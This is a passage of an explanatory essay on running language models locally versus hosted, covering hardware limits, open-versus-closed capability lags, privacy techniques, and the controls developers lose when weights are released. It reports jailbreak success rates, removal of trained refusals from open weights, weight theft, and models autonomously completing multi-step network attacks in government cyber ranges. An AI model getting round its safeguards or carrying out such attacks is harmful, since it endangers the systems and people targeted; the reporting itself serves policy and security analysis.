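The most capable open-weight models released in late 2026 are far too large for a laptop. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion parameters. According to TrustList's *Ergo*, the smallest official version is 626 GB, nearly five times the memory of a 128 GB MacBook Pro. It would fit on twenty RTX 5090 gaming cards, with hardly any room left for working memory. At the price Epoch gave in 2025, just under $2,500 each, the cards alone would cost almost $50,000.

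The French developer Mistral's Large 4, released in October, has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger, with 2.8 trillion. When Moonshot released the weights in November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) described the model as available for independent deployment, which is true for an organisation with a server room but not for someone with an ordinary personal computer.

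| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | Could a person run it at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 15 GB at 4 bits | Yes, on a good laptop or gaming PC |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 19 GB at 4 bits | Yes, on a good laptop or gaming PC |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 63 GB at about 4 bits | Yes, on a 128 GB laptop |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 81 GB at a mixture of precisions, mostly about 2 bits | Yes, on a 128 GB laptop |
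| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | About 500 GB at 4 bits | No, it needs a server |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 626 GB at about 4 bits | No, it needs a server |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | About 1,400 GB at 4 bits | No, it needs several servers or a very large one |

Heavier compression doesn't solve the problem. A programmer known as antirez compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash to an average of about 2.3 bits per parameter, but at that rate Ergo would still take up more than 300 GB.

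Amazon is aiming its open-weight model, Ergo, at companies. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that an enterprise can run the model on its own infrastructure, though Amazon has optimised it for its own chips and it is unclear how easy self-hosting will be at first. Gupta notes in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that self-hosting Ergo costs more and that it trails the best closed models, but that businesses are accepting this to keep their data in house.

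A large law firm could make the same choice. A sole practitioner would probably have to rent a server, so someone else's hardware would again be processing the client's secrets. People who say that open models have nearly caught up may therefore be talking about models that most individuals can't run privately. Comparing the best open models with closed ones doesn't show how far a model on a laptop trails one in a data centre.

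### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, researchers took the best open model available and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better.

This test favours open models because it counts one as caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the statistical resamples. When the researchers required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the average lag at three months.

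Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity (October 2026) and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026). Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

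The real gap between open and closed models may be larger. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't include those in the comparison.

The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo are consistent with this concern. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. But on tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it had kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra 80.8, against 65.4 for Ergo, 58.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 39.4 for Mistral Large 4.

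Ergo's lead over Kimi on Amazon's own tasks calls for some caution, since Amazon built Ergo for this kind of work. But Amazon had no obvious reason to make Ergo look 20 points worse than a competitor's product. Both Ergo and Kimi beat GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, which scored 55.3. Even on this harder test, the best open models were only about six or seven months behind, though that gap can still make a large difference when closed models are improving this fast.

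### How far a laptop trails a data centre

Epoch AI last measured the lag on consumer hardware in August 2025. It compared the best closed models with open models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, fitted a trend line to each group's scores, and averaged the time between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, and a little over seven months on two tests of academic knowledge. On LM Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, it was 12.4 months. Epoch warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

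More recent scores show rapid progress. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that could run at five or more tokens a second on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best model scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024, 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The article compares this with Moore's law, which says the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but the comparison is shaky because a model that scores 40 isn't twice as able as one that scores 20. The improvement is still striking because almost all of it came from better models on similar hardware.

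For comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded a score of 60 for the closed model Claude Fable 5 in June. The open model GLM-5.2, which is too large for a laptop, scored 51, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Artificial Analysis has since given 52 to Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a good laptop. By this measure, a model running on a laptop could match the leading closed models from less than a year earlier.

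In July 2026, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, said that open models were months behind closed ones, but that models run on personal hardware were years behind those run in data centres. The index scores suggest that "years" is too long for someone with an expensive laptop, but the scores probably make local models look better than they are in use.

One reason is that Artificial Analysis tests full-precision models on servers. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that 4-bit compression usually lowers a dense model's score by one to three points, and that heavier compression lowers it somewhat more. Small models may also reach a good score by writing much more reasoning before they answer. Qwen3.8-27B used nearly four times as many tokens as the median model in its class, which means a longer wait on a laptop.

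Most people also don't own a 128 GB laptop or a $2,500 graphics card. A computer with 16 GB of memory, which the operating system and other programs also use, can run only much smaller models. Brundage's estimate may be about right for people with such computers. Nobody seems to have repeated Epoch's measurement for current models, let alone on ordinary laptops, so the size of this gap is much less certain than that of the gap between open and closed models.

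### Are local models good enough for most questions?

The computer scientist Colin Raffel argues in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (2026) that a model doesn't need to match the frontier to be useful. He expects local models to become "good enough" for most tasks whether or not they catch up. He notes that Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which runs at a useful speed on a MacBook Pro, scores close to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 about seven months earlier, and many people already used it for serious work.

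*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on everyday questions. It tested more than 20 open models on about a million questions, half of them real messages to ChatGPT and most of the rest reasoning problems. It counted a model as local if it used no more than 20 billion parameters at a time. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% of the questions successfully, compared with 23.2% for the best local model of 2023 and 48.7% for the best of 2024.

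The headline figure from Saad-Falcon and colleagues is higher, at 88.7%, but it assumes that the user always picks the local model that does best on each question, which nobody can do reliably in advance. It also includes lucky guesses. One of the smaller tests in the study has ten possible answers per question, and if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. For someone who installs one model, the more useful figure is the 71.3% scored by gpt-oss-120b, which needs 63 GB for its weights alone. Qwen3-14B, which fits on a more ordinary machine, averaged 60%.

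Success depended heavily on the type of question. The best single model succeeded on 88.9% of the ChatGPT messages but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems. Even with the best local model chosen for each question, success was above 93% in creative fields and the humanities but about 60% in architecture and engineering. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of ChatGPT queries involve practical guidance, looking for information or writing, areas where local models do well.

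For the ChatGPT messages, a local model succeeded if another language model judged its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. A local model could therefore succeed without matching the best closed models of the time. The study's main results also cover only single questions, not long conversations or work by agents. But the study used models from October 2025, and the best laptop models have improved considerably since then.

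Raffel concedes that local models are still awkward to set up. A user has to work out which models fit, how much compression to accept and which program to run them in, while a hosted service needs only a chat window. He also worries that the companies paying to train the best open models may stop giving them away as costs rise. A model the lawyer has already downloaded would keep working but slowly fall behind newer models.

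### Which tasks cost little to keep local?

The lawyer's question about notice is a good fit for a model running on a laptop. The clause is short and contains everything needed for the answer, and the lawyer can check the answer by rereading the clause. Rewriting a letter, summarising a few pages of notes, sorting emails and translating a message for a first look are also good fits. The best hosted model may write a slightly better answer on tasks like these, but the difference will rarely justify exposing a client's plans.

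Local models are slower and less practical when a task involves a lot of text. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that recent MacBooks produce answers 30% to 50% more slowly once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens, and that the larger models become barely practical beyond 64,000. A lawyer could still use a local model to review a few hundred contracts one at a time overnight, but comparing them all at once would be much harder.

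Small local models are also poorly suited to questions that depend on outside facts. If the lawyer asks whether a recent court decision allows notice by email, the model may not know the case and may invent one. A web search would help, but it would send a query off the lawyer's computer. The lawyer can limit what the query reveals by searching for the legal point without naming the client or the supplier, or can instead give the model a downloaded collection of cases.

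Local models fall furthest behind hosted ones on long technical tasks. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Amazon reports scores of 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, but only 35.7 and 21.3 for the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. Both open models need servers, and a laptop model would probably do worse. An agent may take hundreds of steps, so a small difference in reliability at each step can decide whether it finishes.

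The choice is hardest when a task is both confidential and difficult, such as checking whether the client's whole plan for leaving the contract could lead to a lawsuit. A local model would keep the plan private but might miss a legal risk. A hosted model would be more likely to catch it, so the lawyer has to decide how much of the plan the provider needs to see.

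## Can a hosted model help without learning who asks or what is sensitive?

The lawyer has options between sending the provider everything and sending it nothing. Software on the laptop could mask the names before sending a prompt, or a local model could handle the confidential part of the job and send the provider the rest. The lawyer could also send the whole prompt but hide who wrote it.

A medical question is a harder test of these methods than a contract, because the model often needs the most sensitive facts to answer it. Suppose a woman writes: "I'm Ruth Kellner, born 14 March 1984, and I'm the only vet on our island. I take lithium for bipolar disorder and I've just found out I'm pregnant. Should I stop taking it before I see Dr Osei on Thursday?"

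### Masking names on the device

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds personal details so that other software can mask them. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. The unmasked text never has to leave the machine.

Privacy Filter labels every token of a text in a single pass instead of writing an answer. It has labels for names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. As de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, each label also marks whether a token begins, continues or ends a detail, or forms one by itself. A final step chooses the most likely valid sequence of labels, so that a phone number can't end before it begins. The software then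 replaces each detail with a placeholder such as PRIVATE_PERSON.

OpenAI reports that, on a public set of synthetic texts, the filter found 98% of the personal details and 94% of what it marked was personal. De Bourcy and colleagues found that it did much worse on synthetic medical and legal questions, where it caught 79.5% of the personal tokens and only 41.4% of what it marked counted as personal. The 41.4% figure is a little unfair because the test counted only details about the person asking, so masking a doctor's name was an error. The 79.5% figure matters more for privacy, and it means that about a fifth of the personal text got through. Extra training on a tenth of the available examples raised both figures to about 96%. That kind of training is possible for a hospital with its own records but not for a patient.

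In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter on 32 benchmarks and found it strongest on emails and phone numbers, which look much the same everywhere, and weakest on people's names and postal addresses. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study by researchers who have built a competing tool, found that the filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of criminal case files. The share of names missed can be much lower than that, because a file may contain many names. A filter that caught 90% of names would still miss at least one in 65% of files with ten names each, though a single missed name may be enough to identify someone.

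If the filter worked perfectly on Kellner's message, it would remove her name and date of birth, and probably the doctor's name. It would leave the lithium, the bipolar disorder and the pregnancy, because the model can't answer without them. It would probably also leave "the only vet on our island", even though few people fit that description, because OpenAI trained the filter to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person.

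Researchers have known for decades that indirect details can identify people. *SurrogateShield* (2026) cites a finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Language models make it easier to combine such details. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes earlier work in which an automated system identified 9 of 33 scientists from anonymised interviews. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested several anonymisation tools and found that even the best left some people identifiable through indirect details.

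Masking also hides little from the provider when a customer is logged in, because her name is already on the account. It helps more if the text later reaches someone who can't see the account, such as a thief with a copy of the logs or an opponent in a lawsuit.

### Keeping the confidential part at home

*Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a commercial system that the AI search company Perplexity launched in September 2026 to divide a job between the cloud and the user's Mac. A hosted model breaks the request into smaller tasks. It handles the web research and heavy reasoning, and passes anything that involves private files to a local model, such as Qwen3.6 35B-A3B. Before the Mac sends anything to the cloud, a classifier called the Privacy Gate scans it for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. If it finds any, the user decides whether to share that part or keep the work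 on the Mac.

In Perplexity's demonstration, a lawyer updated a brief using privileged files on the Mac while the hosted model looked up public case law. The private and public parts of that job were easy to separate. But the hosted model plans the work from the request, so a secret typed there, instead of stored in a file, stays private only if the gate detects it. The gate checks for much the same things as Privacy Filter, which don't include statements like "I take lithium".

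In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) measured how dividing the work between a local and a hosted model affects answer quality. The local model rewrites the user's question without the private details and sends the new version to the hosted model. The local model then combines the reply with the original question to write the final answer. They tested the system on 237 real ChatGPT prompts that contained personal information, and another model judged whether each answer was at least as good as the one ChatGPT originally gave.

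| Arrangement | Answers at least as good as the original | Private details sent to the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, full prompt | 88.2% | 100% |
| Hosted model, details masked | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |

Masking made the hosted model's answers worse than the local model's, so these users would have done better to use the local model alone. PAPILLON beat the local model by four points, or about nine answers out of 237, which could partly be luck. The prompts had about three private details each, so PAPILLON leaked roughly one detail for every four or five prompts. It also raised the hosted model's bill for the whole test from 6.3 to 7.6 cents, because the replies were longer. The local model sometimes got the rewritten prompt badly wrong. When one user wanted an email rewritten, it sent the hosted one a question about cheap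 ways to travel.

All these models date from 2024, and both kinds have improved since. A more lasting limitation is that Li and colleagues counted only explicit details, such as names and companies. They note that medical conditions are also private but harder to identify automatically.

Splitting works better on long documents. In *Minions* (2025), Narayan, Biderman and colleagues had a hosted model write a short program that cut a document into pieces and attached a simple question to each. A local model answered the questions and sent back the useful answers, which the hosted model combined. With an 8-billion-parameter local model, the pair achieved 97.9% of the hosted model's accuracy at 18% of its cost, not counting the user's hardware and electricity. On questions about medical records, the pair scored 74.0%, against 74.8% for the hosted model alone and 46.8% for the local model alone.

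These results show that the hosted model doesn't need to read the whole record, but not that the record stays private. Narayan and colleagues set out to save money and did not measure leakage, and their local model sent the hosted model an explanation and a citation with each answer. Even the answer alone can reveal private information, as when the question is which drugs a patient takes.

Kellner could keep her medical records on her laptop and have the local model send the hosted one only a general question about what doctors consider when a patient on lithium becomes pregnant. The provider would see a question that a medical student might ask. The local model would then have to apply the reply to her dose, blood tests and history, which is the hardest part and the one where a small model is most likely to make a mistake. Getting more help would mean revealing more. *Ask Without Telling*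 (2026) warns that follow-up requests can undo the privacy of a safe first question, and that a request can reveal its purpose even with the sensitive values hidden. An agent booking her appointment could also disclose too much. *PrivScope* (2026) uses a similar booking to show how an exact address, calendar entries and insurance details can end up in a request that doesn't need them.

### Hiding who sent the prompt

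Even the medical student's question arrives from Kellner's account and internet address. A *relay* can hide the address by forwarding her message. An ordinary relay could read the message, so she would only have moved her trust from one company to another. A protocol called Oblivious HTTP avoids this by encrypting the message twice. OpenGradient's *private inference* documentation describes how the user's device encrypts the request with the destination server's key and then sends it to the relay. The relay sees her address but can't read the question, and the server that reads it sees only the relay's address. The two operators could still identify her if they compared records, so different companies should run the relay and the server.

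She also has to pay, and a credit card would identify her again. *Blind signatures* solve this by letting a company sign a token without seeing it, much as someone could sign a paper sealed in a carbon-lined envelope by writing on the outside. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) sets out the steps, and small numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each calculation in this example keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

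1. Kellner's device picks a random token number, here 5, and a random disguise, here 2.
2. The issuer has published the exponent 3. The device raises the disguise to that power and multiplies the result by the token number: 2³ × 5 = 40, which leaves 7. It sends 7 to the issuer along with her payment.
3. The issuer signs by raising 7 to its secret exponent, which is also 7 in this example. The result leaves 28, which it sends back.
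4. The device divides 28 by the disguise and gets 14, a valid signature for the number 5.
5. Later, her device sends the pair 5 and 14 through the relay. The server checks that 14³ leaves 5, which proves that the issuer signed the token, and that nobody has used the number 5 before. It then answers her question.

The issuer knows that Kellner paid but saw only 7 and 28. The server sees only 5 and 14. Other token numbers, disguised differently, could also have produced 7, so comparing their records doesn't reveal which token was hers. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret exponent and forge tokens.

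The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* applies this to chatbots. It exchanges a blind-signed ticket for a temporary access key and uses a new key for each session. The provider shouldn't be able to tell whether 100 sessions came from 100 people or from one. The project acknowledges that the provider can still read the prompts.

Prompts can also reveal who wrote them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider that holds a customer's earlier, named chats could recognise the same person in anonymous ones. The attack converted each chat into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then looked for the closest match. The researchers set the matching threshold so that the attack wrongly recognised at most 10% of people with no named history. At that setting, it identified at least one chat for 50%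 to 75% of programmers and up to about 10% of general users.

The programmers were easier to identify because they tend to return to the same projects, and only about 30 of them had earlier chats to match. General users were safer, though one correct match may expose a diagnosis. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style barely helped. Kellner would be hard to recognise if she asked only the medical student's question, but easy if she mentioned the island or had asked about lithium from her own account the month before.

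### Can a provider stop someone it can't identify?

Anonymous access leaves the provider with more control than local use does. The weights stay on its servers, and it can still read each prompt and refuse to answer. But it can't ban a person who sends a harmful prompt, or see that ten harmless-looking requests came from the same person. Providers rely on linking requests in this way to find some kinds of misuse.

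Rescorla and Barnes (2026) write in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an early draft of a standard for automated visitors to websites, that any control that depends on knowing who misbehaved is incompatible with anonymity. Their design can limit how many requests each visitor makes, but it can't support a list of banned visitors or an audit of what one visitor did.

Simple blind-signed tokens are especially weak here. Cloudflare points out that nobody can cancel a token after issuing it, so even if a server blocks one attack, the attacker can continue with the remaining tokens. The provider could block the whole relay, but that would block Kellner too.

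Newer designs recover some control. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, a user gets one credential and can present it a fixed number of times. The server can't link those uses to each other unless the user goes over the limit.

Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose a harsher penalty for model calls. Each user pays a deposit and has a secret key *k*. Every ticket has its own hidden number *a*, and to spend it the user sends *y* = *k* + *ax*, where *x* comes from the text of the request. One equation has two unknowns, so the server learns nothing useful from it. If the user spends the same ticket on a second request, the server has two equations with the same *k* and *a*, so it can solve for the key and take the deposit.

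This catches people who cheat on payment, but someone asking for help with a weapon can pay for every request. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit that the provider can destroy if a request breaks its rules. The provider can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to make false accusations. Their post doesn't explain how the system would find the right deposit from a ticket designed to be untraceable. A well-funded attacker might also be willing to lose the deposit.

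Anonymous Credit Tokens come closer to allowing a real ban. The user hands over a credential with each request, and the server returns a new one with the remaining credit. Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* notes that a server can revoke a credential by setting its credit to zero. A provider that spots a dangerous request immediately could cut off the sender without learning their name. If it notices only a week later, the sender will have exchanged that credential for new ones that the provider can't connect to it. The sender can also buy more credit, because the issuer knows its customers' names but not which of them the provider cut off. A limit of one credential per person per month would only delay their return.

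The provider could try to recognise a banned user by their writing, as Pham and colleagues did. For general users, that would catch at most about one in ten banned users while wrongly flagging up to a tenth of newcomers, which is far too unreliable to enforce a ban. Rate limits are much better at stopping spam and bulk copying of a model's answers. They do little against a patient person who asks one careful question about a pathogen each week, since any limit strict enough to stop that person would also stop Kellner.

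## What control does a developer lose when a model runs on other people's hardware?

Even a provider that can't identify its users can refuse a dangerous request. If those users have the weights, it can't refuse them anything.

The safety argument for hosting predates ChatGPT. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use an AI system without giving them a copy. He thought a developer had to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying it or taking it apart. Software on a user's own computer is poorly protected against such tampering, so Shevlane preferred cloud services.

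### What becomes of each control

Suppose a criminal asks a model for help breaking into the lawyer's firm. If the model is hosted, its developer has probably trained it to refuse, and separate programs on the server can check what goes in and what comes out. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those programs and can remove the refusals trained into it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly got in the way when its staff tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks.

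Hosted models can also fail to refuse. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, declined 91.5% of hacking-related *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, a criminal who tried 20 times on Astra would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But a provider can notice the failed attempts and step in before the twentieth, whereas nobody is monitoring attempts on the criminal's own machine.

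A host can also check who its customers are and help some more than others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A publisher of open weights can ask for a name before each download, but anyone who downloads the file can pass it to people who never gave their names.

Hosts limit how many requests a customer can make, but someone running a downloaded model is limited only by hardware and money. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same number of tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, at their developers' advertised prices. Running either model on private servers would cost a different amount, but probably not enough to deter an organised gang.

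A developer can't cut off a criminal's access to a downloaded model, because there is no account to suspend. If a provider catches a criminal using a hosted model, it can suspend the account. The criminal may open another, but that takes time and perhaps a second stolen credit card.

When researchers discover a new jailbreak, a developer that hosts its model can fix the problem on its own servers. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. The publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a repaired version, and criminals who rely on the jailbreak have good reason not to install it.

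Finally, a host can withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order and announced the same day that it was switching off its two strongest models for every customer. A company that has published weights can delete its download page, but existing copies will keep working.

Some of these controls remain when people use an open-weight model through a cloud company, which can filter prompts and close accounts. But the cloud company then has that control instead of the developer, and a customer it turns away can go to another host.

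The controls also differ in how much they reduce users' privacy. A provider can limit requests or withdraw a model without reading anything. Filtering requires software to read each prompt, though it needn't keep a copy. Suspending someone for a pattern of misuse reduces privacy the most, because the provider usually has to link that person's requests.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Hosting provides these controls only while nobody else has the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, lists 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights. It also defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop the most capable governments, even when they make the theft a top priority. Nevo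 and colleagues thought defending against those governments would take much more investment over several years.

RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" advises developers to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. A developer can do this with a hosted model. If the developer sent the same weights to thousands of customers' computers, a thief would only have to break into the least protected one.

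Hosting also lets a developer slow the theft of a model by limiting outgoing traffic, because answers are much smaller than weights. Servers limited to sending 1 MB a second could still deliver roughly 250,000 tokens of text each second, but a thief would need almost six days to copy 500 GB of weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing traffic for this reason. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its internal systems and encrypted its checkpoints, the copies of the weights it saves during training.

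A competitor can copy some of a model's ability without stealing the weights through *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's answers. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes how DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model to improve small models that people can run at home. A rival could try the same with answers bought from a hosted service. Request limits and identity checks slow this down, but a provider can't rule it out while it sells answers to the public.

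A theft of model weights could do more damage than a public release. When a developer publishes weights, defenders and researchers get them at the same time as criminals, and everyone knows the model is available. After a secret theft, only the thief has the extra copy, and the developer may not know to warn anyone.

### Why release is a one-way decision

AISI describes the loss of control after a release as permanent. A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but it can't take them back once they are published. That is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, even if the model will probably turn out to be harmless.

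Testing before release can't remove all of the uncertainty, because other people may later build tools that get more out of the same weights. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate what open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

A fixed set of weights usually becomes less dangerous with time, because software makers repair the flaws it can find and newer models overtake it. The open models of 2023 are still available, and few people worry about them now. A developer's inability to withdraw a model is a more serious problem where defences improve slowly. A company can patch a browser in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might stay dangerous for years.

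### Can anything replace the lost controls?

Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer, argues that governments have written AI rules assuming that models run in large, visible data centres. An open-weight model on rented servers still partly fits this assumption, because the servers cost money and someone owns the building, but a model on a laptop doesn't. He also values local AI for its privacy and independence, so he looks for ways to manage the risks without banning it.

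His technical proposals include tracking the origin of AI-generated content, offering safe computing environments that users can configure, and having open-source communities share the work of oversight. For policy, he suggests dividing responsibility among several centres of authority instead of giving it to one regulator, and including affected communities in the decisions. He also proposes legal *safe harbours*, which protect people from liability if they meet certain conditions.

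These ideas would mostly help people who want to behave well. A law firm might run its model in a restricted environment that stops it from sending files elsewhere, and a safe harbour would give the firm another reason to do so, but a criminal would turn the restrictions off. Tracking content may help others recognise a fake video after someone has posted it, but it would not prevent a break-in. None of the proposals gives anyone a way to stop a person misusing a model at home, and it is hard to see how any could without monitoring private computers.

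Sokhansanj also admits that direct evidence about the misuse of local AI is limited, partly because such misuse is hard to trace. He extrapolates much of his case for the risks from research on hosted models.

### Why the stakes depend on capability

It matters very little if a developer loses control of the modestly capable model on the lawyer's laptop, but the case for hosting is much stronger when a model can carry out an attack by itself.

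OpenAI rates its models for dangerous abilities, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to be rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

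A company may benefit from claiming that its product is powerful, so outside tests are useful here. AISI tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it used a range named The Last Ones, where the model must complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

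AISI then spent five months building a much harder range with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
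|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before, and it agreed that the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since no defenders were watching the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Another outside test, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, showed clearer limits. It used challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

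AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results are a better guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what anyone could do if OpenAI published the weights, than to what an ordinary OpenAI customer can do. With about $168 and a night of computing, someone who had the weights might get through defences that professionals had spent months preparing.

### Does it help to withhold one model?

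A critic might reply that it's pointless for OpenAI to guard Astra if someone else will soon publish an equally good model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging such cases by *marginal risk*, meaning the extra harm that open models make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, web search and other existing tools.

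Kapoor and colleagues' method starts by naming a specific threat, such as automated break-ins. An analyst then works out how serious the threat already is and how well existing defences deal with it, looks for evidence that open models make it worse, and asks how easily defenders could adapt. The analyst should also state the assumptions behind the conclusion. The researchers applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that the research wasn't good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models either way.

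If GLM-5.2 can already do what the criminal attacking the law firm needs, publishing another model of the same strength adds almost nothing. Publishing Astra's weights would add whatever Astra can do that GLM-5.2 can't, until another open model could do the same. AISI's estimate of a four to seven month lag suggests how long that might take.

The method has a weakness when many developers use it. If five companies each publish a model slightly better than the last, each can honestly say it added little, but together they may have added a lot. Withholding a model has a similar problem, because it only delays the release of a comparable model until another company publishes one. The delay is longer if several leading developers hold back together.

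David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, made a version of the critic's argument in July 2026. He saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones already perform, and pointed to a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One developer's account is weak evidence, but the principle is sound for tasks that open models can already do. It doesn't justify publishing a model that can do things no open model can.

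Anthropic has used a marginal-risk argument to defend a hosted model. When the government objected to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without being jailbroken.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using software that lets an AI agent search for and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

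None of the exploited weaknesses was new, and the agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical criminal didn't already have. But attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent. This counts as marginal risk, since attackers who can try more targets are more dangerous. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many bought hosted access from resellers. If most bought from resellers, publishing fewer weights would make little difference, and hosts would need to get better at checking their customers.

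### Who controls the off switch?

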